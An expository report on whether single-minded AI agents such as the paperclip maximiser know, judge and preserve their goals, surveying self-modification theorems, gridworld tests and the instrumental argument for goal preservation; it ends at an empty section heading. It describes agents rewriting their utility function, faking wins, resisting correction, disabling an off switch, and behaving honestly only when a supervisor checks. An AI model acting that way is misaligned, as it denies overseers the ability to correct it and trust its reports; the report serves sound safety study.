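# Self-reflection and goal stability in single-minded AI agents

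## What it means for an agent to know and examine its own goal

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is the best-known example of a single-minded agent, which has one final goal that nothing in its own workings revises. Writers on AI risk use such agents to work out what a very capable machine might do if its designers gave it a bad goal, or if the process that produced it left it with a goal nobody chose. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, credits the example to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety. He has since said that he had in mind the second case, a goal nobody chose.

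Whether a paperclip-making machine knows that it wants paperclips depends on what it represents and can reason from, so one can ask the question without deciding whether the machine is conscious. Published descriptions support both answers. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a superintelligence that makes paperclips and resists with all its might any attempt to alter that goal. To resist on purpose, it must represent its goal and what would follow from losing it, so Bostrom's machine must know what it wants. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a machine that works on two questions: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. Neither question has to refer to the machine itself. Yudkowsky adds that the simplest mathematical specifications of such agents give them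 no way to modify themselves. In principle, an agent built to one of those specifications could turn a planet into paperclips without ever representing that paperclips are its goal.

The same name therefore refers to two different machines, and it is easy to switch from one to the other mid-argument without noticing.

### What counts as having a goal

A goal-directed agent chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) shows where such behavior begins with a series of increasingly sophisticated examples. The simplest systems respond to their current input by a fixed rule, such as a thermostat that turns on the heat below a set temperature or a robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it meets an obstacle. A better vacuum cleaner keeps track of where it has been to avoid cleaning the same spot twice. A robot taxi is goal-based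 if it uses a model of the city to compare routes until it finds one that gets the passenger to their destination on time. It is utility-based if it also scores the possible results for time, cost and comfort and takes the route with the highest expected score. The rule that assigns the scores is its utility function.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives an observation and returns an action. A utility function *u* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible history of actions and observations. The value of a way of acting is the expected sum of these numbers, with a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later steps count for less:

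V = E[ u(h₁) + γ·u(h₂) + γ²·u(h₃) + … ]

Here h₁ is the history after one more step, h₂ the history after two, and so on. A fully rational agent always takes an action with the highest V. The function *u* determines which action is best, but the formula doesn't require the agent to have any belief about *u*, and the agent's model of the world may not include it.

An agent's final goal, which some authors call a terminal goal, is what it pursues for its own sake. It pursues an instrumental goal only because doing so helps with another goal. For a paperclip maximiser, making paperclips is a final goal and getting steel is an instrumental one, so it would switch from steel to a cheaper metal if it found one. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns. A change in an agent's behaviour is therefore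 weak evidence that its final goal has changed.

Before asking whether a system knows its goal, we have to decide whether it has one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any system with outputs can be described as if it pursued a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour. An observer needs some further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones, and the paper holds that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

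Orseau and colleagues propose a principle that at least yields numbers. They compare two descriptions of the same system: as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs directly, and as an "agent", which optimises some function. In their test a triangle moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons in it. A device here is a table that assigns a move to each combination of the last move and the kind of cell ahead, and there are about 10¹⁴ such tables. An agent has one of just four goals, one per balloon. The observer starts at even odds and updates on the triangle's moves:

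P(agent | moves) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that the description in question gave to the moves. On this approach the thermostat sits on the borderline, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, falls well on the agent side. Used without any search it merely reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

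This is a minimal sense of having a goal, and probably the right one to start from. It concerns which description is most useful to an observer and leaves open what, if anything, the system represents about itself.

### Pursuing a goal, representing it, judging it

Pursuing a goal, representing that one has it, and judging whether to have it are three different abilities. An agent can pursue a goal without representing it, and can represent a goal without ever judging it, but it cannot judge a goal that it cannot represent.

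A program can act as if it is pursuing a goal without representing that goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the program's play, although nothing in the program amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen. The program might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and move the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves will score well, so it will bring the queen out early. Or the program might be poor at controlling the centre, so that good opponents regularly force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in this second case early queen play is really the opponent's goal.

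His third case matters most here. Suppose the programmer did write an instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins argues that the program still does not believe that it should, because it executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule of stretching when pulled. The instruction is in a file on the computer's disk, but the software that runs the program reads that file, and the chess player does not. For a system to believe what a representation says, Cummins requires at least that the system can use the representation as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence.

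The same test works for goals. A machine knows its goal, in the sense that matters for arguments about AI risk, if it can use "my goal is to make paperclips" as a premise in its reasoning. A line of code that defines the goal does not meet the test, even if a human can easily read it. The test is much harder to apply to a trained neural network, which has no list of stored sentences to search.

A self-model is an agent's representation of itself as part of the world, including its goal and how that goal drives its later actions. An agent can have only part of a self-model. A vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been represents its own past positions but not why it cleans. Another agent might store the fact that its goal is G without connecting this to what it will do tomorrow, and so could not work out what it would lose if its goal changed.

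An agent needs a standard to judge a goal by. In instrumental reflection, it takes its final goal as given and examines its plans and subgoals in that light. In reflection on final goals, it asks whether the final goal is the one to have. A paperclip maximiser with a self-model may do a lot of instrumental reflection. It can look for errors in its reasoning, redesign its memory, or write itself a new decision procedure. Yudkowsky stresses that it would choose the new procedure by the number of paperclips that would result, and would never ask whether the procedure is justified. It could even examine its final goal in the same way, by asking whether wanting paperclips is a good way to get paperclips, to which the answer is nearly always yes.

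Humans sometimes have desires about their own desires. A gambler may want to gamble and also want to stop wanting to, and philosophers call the second want a second-order desire. But people are often poor at representing their goals. Bostrom notes that humans have competing drives, plans and ideals, with no obvious way to identify a top goal among them, and that they may not have one. So a person may sincerely question an ambition while being wrong about what motivates them, a mistake that a machine with an explicit, labelled goal might never make.

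| System | Pursues a goal | Represents that it has the goal | Judges whether to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | On some descriptions | No | No |
| Ordinary chess engine | Yes, winning the game | No | No |
| Paperclip maximiser without a self-model | Yes | No | No |
| Paperclip maximiser with a self-model | Yes | Yes | Only by counting paperclips |
| Human | Yes, usually several | In part | Sometimes |

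### Stability and preservation

Goal stability means that an agent's final goal stays the same over time, whatever the cause. Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, means that the agent acts to keep its final goal the same. A thermostat set to 20 degrees may hold a room at that temperature for years, so its goal, if one grants it a goal, is very stable. But the thermostat does nothing to preserve that goal, and if somebody turns the dial to 17, it regulates to 17 from then on.

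An agent can also try to preserve its goal without the goal being stable. Someone who takes a vow may avoid every influence that could weaken it and still lose the conviction ten years later. A machine could guard its goal and still lose it to a more powerful opponent or a fault in its own storage.

An observer who has only seen a goal stay constant cannot tell which of these things is going on. It is more informative to watch the agent when something threatens to change its goal and it has the means to interfere. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the general point that outside constraints can keep a system from doing what it otherwise could, so its behaviour alone is a poor guide to its capacities. If a paperclip maximiser knew its goal but could not access its own code or influence its owners, it would look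 just as passive as the thermostat when they changed its settings.

Agents also do not need perfectly stable goals to count as agents. Orseau and colleagues let the triangle in their grid switch balloons partway through, with a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t, and still class it as an agent as long as switches are rare. Goal stability is therefore an additional assumption, and anyone who makes it has to argue for it.

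### Planning ability without self-knowledge

Common definitions of agency do not require a machine to know what it is doing, even if it is clever enough to run a paperclip industry. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a system to generate actions toward an objective, have a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that model changes. A thermostat does not qualify because it has no such model of its own. A system could meet all these conditions without representing its objective as its own.

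The AI researcher Richard Ngo treats self-knowledge as one of six separate dimensions of goal-directed agency. Self-awareness, as he calls it, is an agent's understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Planning is considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones, and consequentialism is choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale is sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future. Coherence is being internally united behind the plan the system judges best, and flexibility is adapting that plan as circumstances change. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a system can be high on one and low on another.

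Ngo's own example of low self-awareness is a system trained on abstract, third-person data, which might develop a very sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the system and its outputs. An advanced physics model could be like this. A more familiar case is a chess engine, which looks many moves ahead but models only the board. Conversely, a question-answering system might describe itself and its training accurately without making any long-term plans.

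Self-awareness in Ngo's sense also requires less than a full self-model. An animal that takes account of its own body as it moves has some self-awareness, even if it does not represent its ultimate goal. Ngo thinks that more intelligent systems develop the components of agency more easily, but that they do so only if training selects for those components. If he is right, we cannot infer how much a system knows about its own goal from how well it plans.

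In some formal models, an agent's knowledge of its own goal is an assumption. Belief-desire-intention models describe an agent by its beliefs, its goals and its intentions, which are the courses of action it has committed to. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) sets out a version with the axiom GOAL(φ) ⊃ BEL(GOAL(φ)), which means that an agent that has a goal believes that it has it. The paper also uses "single-minded" in a technical sense that is easy to confuse with the sense used in this report. Its single-minded agent keeps an *intention* until it believes that it has achieved it or that it is no longer possible. In the AI risk literature, the final goal is what persists, and a paperclip maximiser can drop hopeless intentions while keeping that goal.

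### Two theses and two simple models

Much of the argument about single-minded agents rests on two theses that Bostrom named. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build.

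According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Self-preservation is the standard example, since an agent that still exists later can usually do more to achieve its goal. Bostrom also counts goal preservation among these instrumental goals.

An agent can act on that last item only if it has the necessary self-knowledge, and the two simple models differ in this respect. An agent without a self-model plans and acts to achieve its goal but has no representation of having one. However capable it is at making paperclips, it cannot set out to defend its goal or come to doubt it. If its goal changes, the cause is outside interference or a side effect of something the agent did for other reasons.

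The other model is an agent that knows its goal but never questions it. This agent can predict what it would do with a different goal. If its goal is to make paperclips, the usual argument is that it would resist the change because fewer paperclips would result. The blogger nostalgebraist's "wrapper-mind" fits this model, since its outermost process optimises for a fixed final goal and directs all its other abilities. Such an agent may understand itself better than any human does, and it may know every argument against filling the world with paperclips, but its only standard for judging those arguments is how many paperclips would result.

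## How agents without a model of themselves treat their goals

An agent that does not represent its own goal can still act in a way that makes it lose that goal. How easily this happens depends on which actions the agent expects to take later and which utility function its planner uses to score their results. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses these two design choices for three idealised agents. The "ignorant" agent comes closest to one without a self-model, and its behaviour follows from the way most theory separates an agent from its world.

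### The standard agent-environment model

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, an agent and an environment take turns, as in Orseau and colleagues' formula. At step t, the agent takes action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which is everything it observes, including any reward. A policy is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history of actions and percepts. The agent's belief gives the probability of each possible percept after any history and action.

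In the standard model, an agent's actions change only the environment, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) calls this assumption "dualistic", because neither side can reach inside the computer that runs the other. Real agents are programs on machines that are themselves part of the world. A robot with arms could open its own casing, and a program with write access to a disk could overwrite its own files. The standard model cannot represent how such actions would change the agent, because it assumes that the same policy chooses every action, whatever the agent has done before.

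The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter, a co-author of Everitt's, defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts in response to its actions. It gives shorter programs more weight, discards those that contradict its history, and plans with the rest:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

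Here q runs over the programs that fit the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and r is the reward in each percept. The sums average over what AIXI might observe, and each "max" picks the best action at a later step, up to a final step m. No real computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI defines ideal behaviour that programmers can only approximate.

The chain of "max" operators contains the dualistic assumption, because it treats every later action as chosen by AIXI itself, undamaged and with the same aim. AIXI also cannot find a full copy of itself among the programs it considers, because those programs are all computable and AIXI is not. Although it can represent a world in which its camera goes dark, it cannot represent one in which the process that chooses its actions has stopped or has begun to choose by a different standard.

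Writers on AI safety use the anvil problem to illustrate how an agent without a model of itself can destroy itself. Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI on a computer in its head and is holding an anvil above it. The robot has seen anvils flatten boxes. A person in its place would infer that dropping the anvil would flatten the computer and end all their thinking. The robot can predict that its head will be flattened, but nothing in its model connects its head with the choice of its next action, so it drops the anvil if it expects even a little reward for doing so.

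The closest AIXI can come to modeling its own destruction is a program in which the reward is zero after the anvil falls, whatever AIXI does. It has no direct evidence for such a program because it has never been destroyed, and it could not learn from being destroyed once. Its designers could train it to avoid anvils by punishing it whenever it goes near one, but it would not represent why it avoids them, and the designers would have to repeat the training for every other hazard. A file that contains the agent's objective raises the same difficulty, because to a dualistic agent, overwriting that file is like changing any other.

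### Letting actions change the agent

Everitt and colleagues keep the cycle of actions and percepts but give each action two parts. In their policy modification model, the agent picks an action in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. In their utility modification model, it picks an action in the world and its next utility function. This changes its policy too, because its later self does whatever scores well under the new function. The agent can leave itself unchanged by picking the policy or utility function it already has.

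An agent can modify its own policy by accident, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer, or on purpose, as when a humanoid robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a policy specifies a response to every possible history. An agent that turns left for a week and then starts to turn right after seeing more evidence has followed one policy throughout.

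The model allows the agent to make nearly any modification at any step, so if an agent avoids harmful modifications, it is not for lack of opportunity. The model also assumes that utility functions and beliefs do not depend on the modifications. For instance, a utility function that counts paperclips includes no penalty for modifications.

To evaluate a modification, an agent has to predict what it will do afterwards. The *ignorant measure* is a probability distribution over futures in which all later actions follow the agent's current policy, whatever modifications it has made. Under the *realistic measure*, each action follows the policy in force at that step. The two measures model the environment in the same way and differ only in how they predict the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that agents with a dualistic picture of the world typically predict in the ignorant way. They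 judge every agent's performance by its original utility function under the realistic measure, which reflects how well the designers' objective would actually be met.

### Three value functions and three theorems

Let h be the history so far and a an action, including any modification. Let h′ be the history once the next percept has arrived. The value Q of taking the action can then take three forms:

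- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_new(h′) + γ·V(h′, π_old) ]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u_old(h′) + γ·V(h′, π_old) ]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_old(h′) + γ·V(h′, π_new) ]

"Old" marks what the agent has before the action, and "new" marks what it has afterward. V is the value of everything that follows, and γ is the discount factor. The ignorant and realistic agents score all later steps with u_old, while the hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it has at that step.

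The paper's example of a hedonistic agent is a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves as strings such as "Knight F3" and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its initial utility function equals the latest reward, and its designer expects it to look for good moves. Instead it discovers that, because of a bug, the interface also accepts the string setAgentUtility("return 1"), which replaces its utility function with the constant 1. After submitting this command, it has maximum utility at every step, and its only remaining task is to make sure nobody changes the function back.

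The first theorem generalises this by showing that, under the hedonistic value function, a policy that always installs the constant utility 1 is optimal, whatever it does in the world. A utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is the maximum because utility never exceeds 1. The hedonistic formula above uses the old policy to predict later actions, but the result also holds for a version that predicts them correctly. Predicting its own actions correctly therefore does not help an agent that scores outcomes with its future utility function. In the worst case, it becomes what Everitt and colleagues call a survival agent, which cares only about continuing to exist. It might equally be indifferent to being switched off, and the theorem does not determine which.

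Self-modification provably makes no difference to the value an ignorant agent assigns to a plan. Two plans may agree on every action in the world and differ only in which policy the agent installs at the next step. Because the world action is the same, the next percepts have the same probabilities, and the utility function is also the same. The agent predicts its later actions from its current policy, so it expects to act the same way afterwards under either plan. Both plans so get the same score, even if one installs a policy that smashes the agent's own circuits. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself or not at any step, since its calculation gives it no reason to prefer the harmless choice.

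The realistic agent makes only modifications that are harmless by its original standard. If a new policy would act worse by that standard after some possible percept, installing it would have a strictly lower expected value than keeping the present policy, because the model gives every percept a nonzero probability. An optimal agent would therefore not install it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a policy it installs may be terrible in situations it will never reach.

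A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone even if it found the bug, because a later self with constant utility would have no reason to win at chess. But Everitt and colleagues point out that it might tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins. That would change the percept but not the utility function, so the theorem does not rule it out. The theorem also applies to whatever function the agent started with, so an agent given a mistaken one would resist its designers' corrections. A realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop exploring, if exploring lowers its utility, or to stop learning what people value, if that learning would change its initial function.

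Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this holds only if the agent can anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. The ignorant agent cannot anticipate those consequences, and the hedonistic agent judges the future by a different utility function. The proofs also assume that the agent already knows which actions would modify it and how. A real system would have to learn this.

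### A paperclip machine with a rewrite command

In a small constructed example, a machine makes 0.8 paperclips per step, and its utility at each step is the number of clips it has just made. Its discount factor is 0.9. One of its commands replaces this utility function with a constant 1. When the machine gives that command, it still makes 0.8 clips in that step but none afterwards, because every action then scores the same and it sits idle.

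If it never gives the command, the machine can expect a discounted total of 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8 clips. All three agents agree on that. They disagree about the value of rewriting:

- The hedonistic agent scores every step with the new function and gets 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Since 10 is more than 8, it rewrites.
- The ignorant agent counts 0.8 clips now and expects to go on making clips as before, so it gets 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8. The two options tie, and it may do either.
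- The realistic agent counts 0.8 clips now and predicts that its later self will make none. It gets 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8, compares this with 8, and refuses.

Now suppose that giving the command also happens to produce 0.1 extra clips at once, perhaps because it frees some memory.

| Agent | Value of not rewriting | Value of rewriting | Value of rewriting with 0.1 extra clips | Choice when the extra clips are on offer |
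|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | 8.1 | Rewrites |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Refuses |

The ignorant agent now rewrites itself too, giving up nearly all its future clips to gain a tenth of a clip. In the theorem about ignorant agents, rewriting only tied with not rewriting, because the formal model lets an agent combine any action in the world with any modification. Outside the model, an action often brings a modification with it. For example, a rover that takes the shortest route over a rock cannot avoid the damage to its computer.

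If the realistic agent plans far ahead, it would accept only if it immediately got more than 7.2 extra clips, but if it looked only one step ahead, 0.1 extra clips would be enough.

The ignorant machine is still trying to get more paperclips when it gives the command, and it gives the command because it calculates that doing so will produce more of them. Its model doesn't include the possibility of losing this goal, so it can neither defend the goal nor reject it.

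The hedonistic machine scores outcomes with whichever utility function will be in force, so a function that returns 1 for everything gets the highest score. The machine does not compare paperclips with some better aim, so it does not reject them either, at least if rejecting a goal means finding something wrong with it.

An observer who saw an agent give the command and fall idle could not tell whether it was the ignorant agent or the hedonistic one. The two would behave differently if giving the command used up 0.1 clips. The ignorant agent would compare 7.9 with 8 and decline, while the hedonistic agent would still compare 10 with 8 and go ahead. But the ignorant agent would then behave exactly like the realistic one, and the observer might conclude that it was protecting its goal when it was only saving a tenth of a clip.

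### The whisky and gold test

In 2017 Leike and colleagues built a small experiment on self-modification. An agent moves around a grid that contains a flask of whisky and some gold. Reaching the gold earns 50 points and ends the episode. Stepping onto the whisky earns 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that it makes at random, to 0.9. The agent then takes far longer to reach the gold, so the sensible route goes around the flask. The agent receives a signal indicating whether it has drunk the whisky.

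The experimenters trained each agent for a million steps from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. They used Rainbow, an algorithm that adds several improvements to DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), in two versions that differ in how they update the estimated value of a move. After an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the two versions adjust the estimate towards these targets:

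- Q-learning: r + γ·max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

Rainbow DQN, which uses the first rule, learned to drink the whisky, while Rainbow Sarsa learned to avoid it. The team also trained A2C, which learns a policy directly, on the other grids. The whisky test does not apply to A2C because it has no exploration rate of this kind that the whisky could raise.

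The agent drinks the whisky because Q-learning calculates the value of the next square from the best move available there, which is to head for the gold, even though a drunk agent moves at random nine times out of ten. This resembles the ignorant agent's prediction that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. More experience of being drunk does not correct the error, because the update rule doesn't take into account the move the agent actually makes next. Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its updates used the rewards from three successive steps instead of one.

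The whisky impairs the agent's control over its movements but does not change its reward function. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether an agent takes account of changes to itself, which it must do to defend any goal, but little evidence about goals themselves.

Leike and colleagues explained the difference between the two versions with a standard distinction in reinforcement learning. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the value of a policy other than the one that generates their experience, while on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa estimate the value of the policy they are following. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that this cannot be the whole explanation, because one of two on-policy variants of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning. That variant, Virtual Sarsa, updates on an action drawn from the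 agent's intended policy, before the whisky or anything else interferes. The other, Empirical Sarsa, updates on the action that the environment carries out.

They repeated the whisky test on a smaller grid with these algorithms and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that earn more. Because random moves do less harm on a small grid, they biased the drunk agent's moves away from the gold. They also used another grid from 2017, in which one square has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a longer route over a button, but the designers want it not to press the button.

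| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | No | Yes |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted on both grids. Algorithms that account for interference with their actions avoid both the whisky and being switched off, while those that ignore interference avoid neither. So an agent may leave its off switch alone simply because its learning rule doesn't account for being switched off.

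### Language models on the same grid

Two studies from 2026 gave the whisky test to language models, and their results are harder to interpret. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) described the grid in words to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, calling the whisky an "item" worth 5 points without mentioning its effect. Each model had to plan its whole route in advance. With a fixed prompt, both models went for the item and typically failed to reach the gold. Their median score was 1 point, compared with 44 for the detour. When the models could review three attempts and write new instructions for themselves, both switched to the detour after one review, even if their score was the only feedback.

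The models learned this from consequences, and may have needed very little self-knowledge to do so. An instruction to avoid the item works whether or not the model that wrote it understands that the item disrupts its control of its own movements. Leike and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that problems of this type tend to correct themselves, because an agent that becomes more robust also collects more reward.

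In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) showed four models the grid as text and told them nothing about the objective or the rewards. The models averaged between 43.8 and 47.9 points, and Çağatan and Zhao describe the task as nearly solved. GPT-5-mini's top score of 47.9 is higher than the 44 points that Gallego gives for the safe detour, so it probably drank the whisky in some runs and reached the gold without much trouble. If so, high scores in this version are poor evidence that a model avoids harming itself.

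In the off-switch test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden measure of safety, which rewards an agent for not resisting interruption. But when Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked onto the square and, once the environment had frozen it, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". Its high score therefore did not reflect acceptance of being shut down, since it had never represented the square as something that could stop it.

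### Modelling the self, or ignoring changes on purpose

One remedy for an agent's ignorance of itself is to give it a self-model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a framework for "self-modeling" agents that have limited resources and are part of the world they act on. The framework is meant partly to let an agent evaluate an increase in its own computing resources. AIXI doesn't need this ability because it already has unlimited computation, but a real machine needs some way to connect a faster processor with better decisions later. Hibbard also wanted his agents to be able to avoid being predicted by other agents.

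His third purpose concerns the goal itself. Hibbard thinks that people cannot write down their values as rules and that a machine should learn them statistically. The machine's utility function then depends on facts about people, which its actions can change. The machine might find it easier to change what people value than to give them what they value now. Hibbard therefore proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the point of view of people at another time. He hoped that self-modelling would also help by preventing inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the definition it came from.

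Hibbard proved in 2012 that a certain kind of agent has an optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues object that this result is too weak to be reassuring, because it is also true of ignorant agents, which can wreck themselves and still be optimal. Their own theorem about realistic agents covers every optimal policy.

A designer may also prefer an agent that ignores some changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still choose its actions with the ignorant value function. It could correctly predict what would happen after a rewrite, but the prediction would not affect its plans. Like the ignorant agent, which lacks this knowledge, it gives no weight to its goal's survival.

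In later work on reward tampering (an agent's interference with the process that determines its reward), Everitt and co-authors made this a deliberate design option. The agent scores its plans with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by installing an easier one. It also plans as though that function will keep guiding its actions, even if it has evidence that somebody is about to replace the function, so it has no reason to protect it. This would make the agent easier for people to correct, but would also leave it with no reason to avoid an accidental change.

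Langlois and Everitt proved a version of this for changes to an agent's actions. Q-learning is designed to find values that satisfy Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ], which has no term for interference with the agent's choices. Given enough experience of every state and action, the algorithm therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can use implicit assumptions like this to deliberately make an agent ignore parts of its environment.

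In an experiment on oversight, Langlois and Everitt let agents choose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. The agent could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborted the attempt and the agent lost 3 points. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor consistently caught them. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring agents arguably the best of the four, because their failures made the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

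An agent that ignores changes to its actions also fails to learn to avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt show that a designer can sometimes prevent this by choosing which changes the agent ignores. If the learning algorithm records the action the agent intended, instead of the random one the whisky substituted, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to walk around the flask. For interruptions, the designer can still record the action that was actually carried out, so that the agent continues to ignore its off switch. The method works only when the interference depends solely on the current state and the action the policy picks there. It could not handle the supervisor in the oversight experiment, who looks at what the policy would do in a different state.

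## Why an agent that knows its goal is expected to protect it

An agent that can predict how it would behave with a different final goal will usually find that the change would lead to less of what it now wants. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro based an argument on this in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, and Bostrom restated it in 2012. Their argument is the main reason writers on AI risk expect a capable machine to resist people who try to correct its goal.

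*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts how Omohundro reasoned from microeconomics. He assumed that a system acts rationally with respect to some goal, and concluded that it would have several "drives" whatever the goal was, even if nobody had programmed them in. *Instrumental succession* notes that by "drive" he meant a tendency, not a psychological mechanism. Bostrom still avoided the word because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He remarks that people aren't normally said to have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so averts trouble that would get in the way of many of their goals. The machine in his argument likewise protects its goal because it has worked out what would happen otherwise.

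### The argument step by step

Bostrom needs only two sentences for the core of the argument. With its assumptions written out, it runs as follows:

1. The agent compares its options by how well they serve the final goal it has now.
2. It foresees that its later self will act on whatever goal it has by then.
3. A later self with a different goal would usually do less for the present goal.
4. The agent therefore avoids changes to its final goal when it can, unless avoiding them costs more than it saves.

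The usual illustration is a story about Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He predicts that he would murder people if he took it, judges this outcome by what he wants now, and refuses. The later Gandhi might be content with his murders, but this does not affect the decision, because the present Gandhi makes it.

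Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser. Suppose the machine considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. In most situations, keeping its current goal would lead to more.

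One can also write the argument as a comparison of costs and benefits. Let K be the amount of what the agent now wants that it expects if it keeps its goal, and C the amount it expects if its goal changes. Let q be the amount by which some precaution would lower the probability of a change, and c the cost of the precaution. The agent takes the precaution if

q · (K − C) > c

Suppose a machine expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips with its present goal and none with a new one. A precaution that lowers the chance of a change by 2 percentage points then adds 20,000 paperclips to its expected total. The machine will take the precaution if doing so means making 5,000 fewer paperclips, but not if it means making 50,000 fewer. A machine may therefore understand what it stands to lose and still leave its code open to its owners, because guarding the code would reduce its output by more than the expected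 gain.

An agent without a self-model cannot make this comparison, because it does not foresee that its later self will act on a new goal. If Gandhi were such an agent, he would predict his behaviour after the pill from the wishes he has now, and so would expect to go on sparing people. K and C would look the same to him, so he would see no value in any precaution and would take the pill if offered a penny. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that reasons this way ignorant. Their hedonistic agent would instead judge the pill by how satisfied the murderous Gandhi would be. Only their realistic agent satisfies both of the first two premises, and the theorem about it is a formal version of Omohundro's claim.

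Bostrom expects that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise reasons to protect its goal. Other things may not be equal, because an agent can get better at planning without gaining a model of itself.

### Goals, survival and agents with several aims

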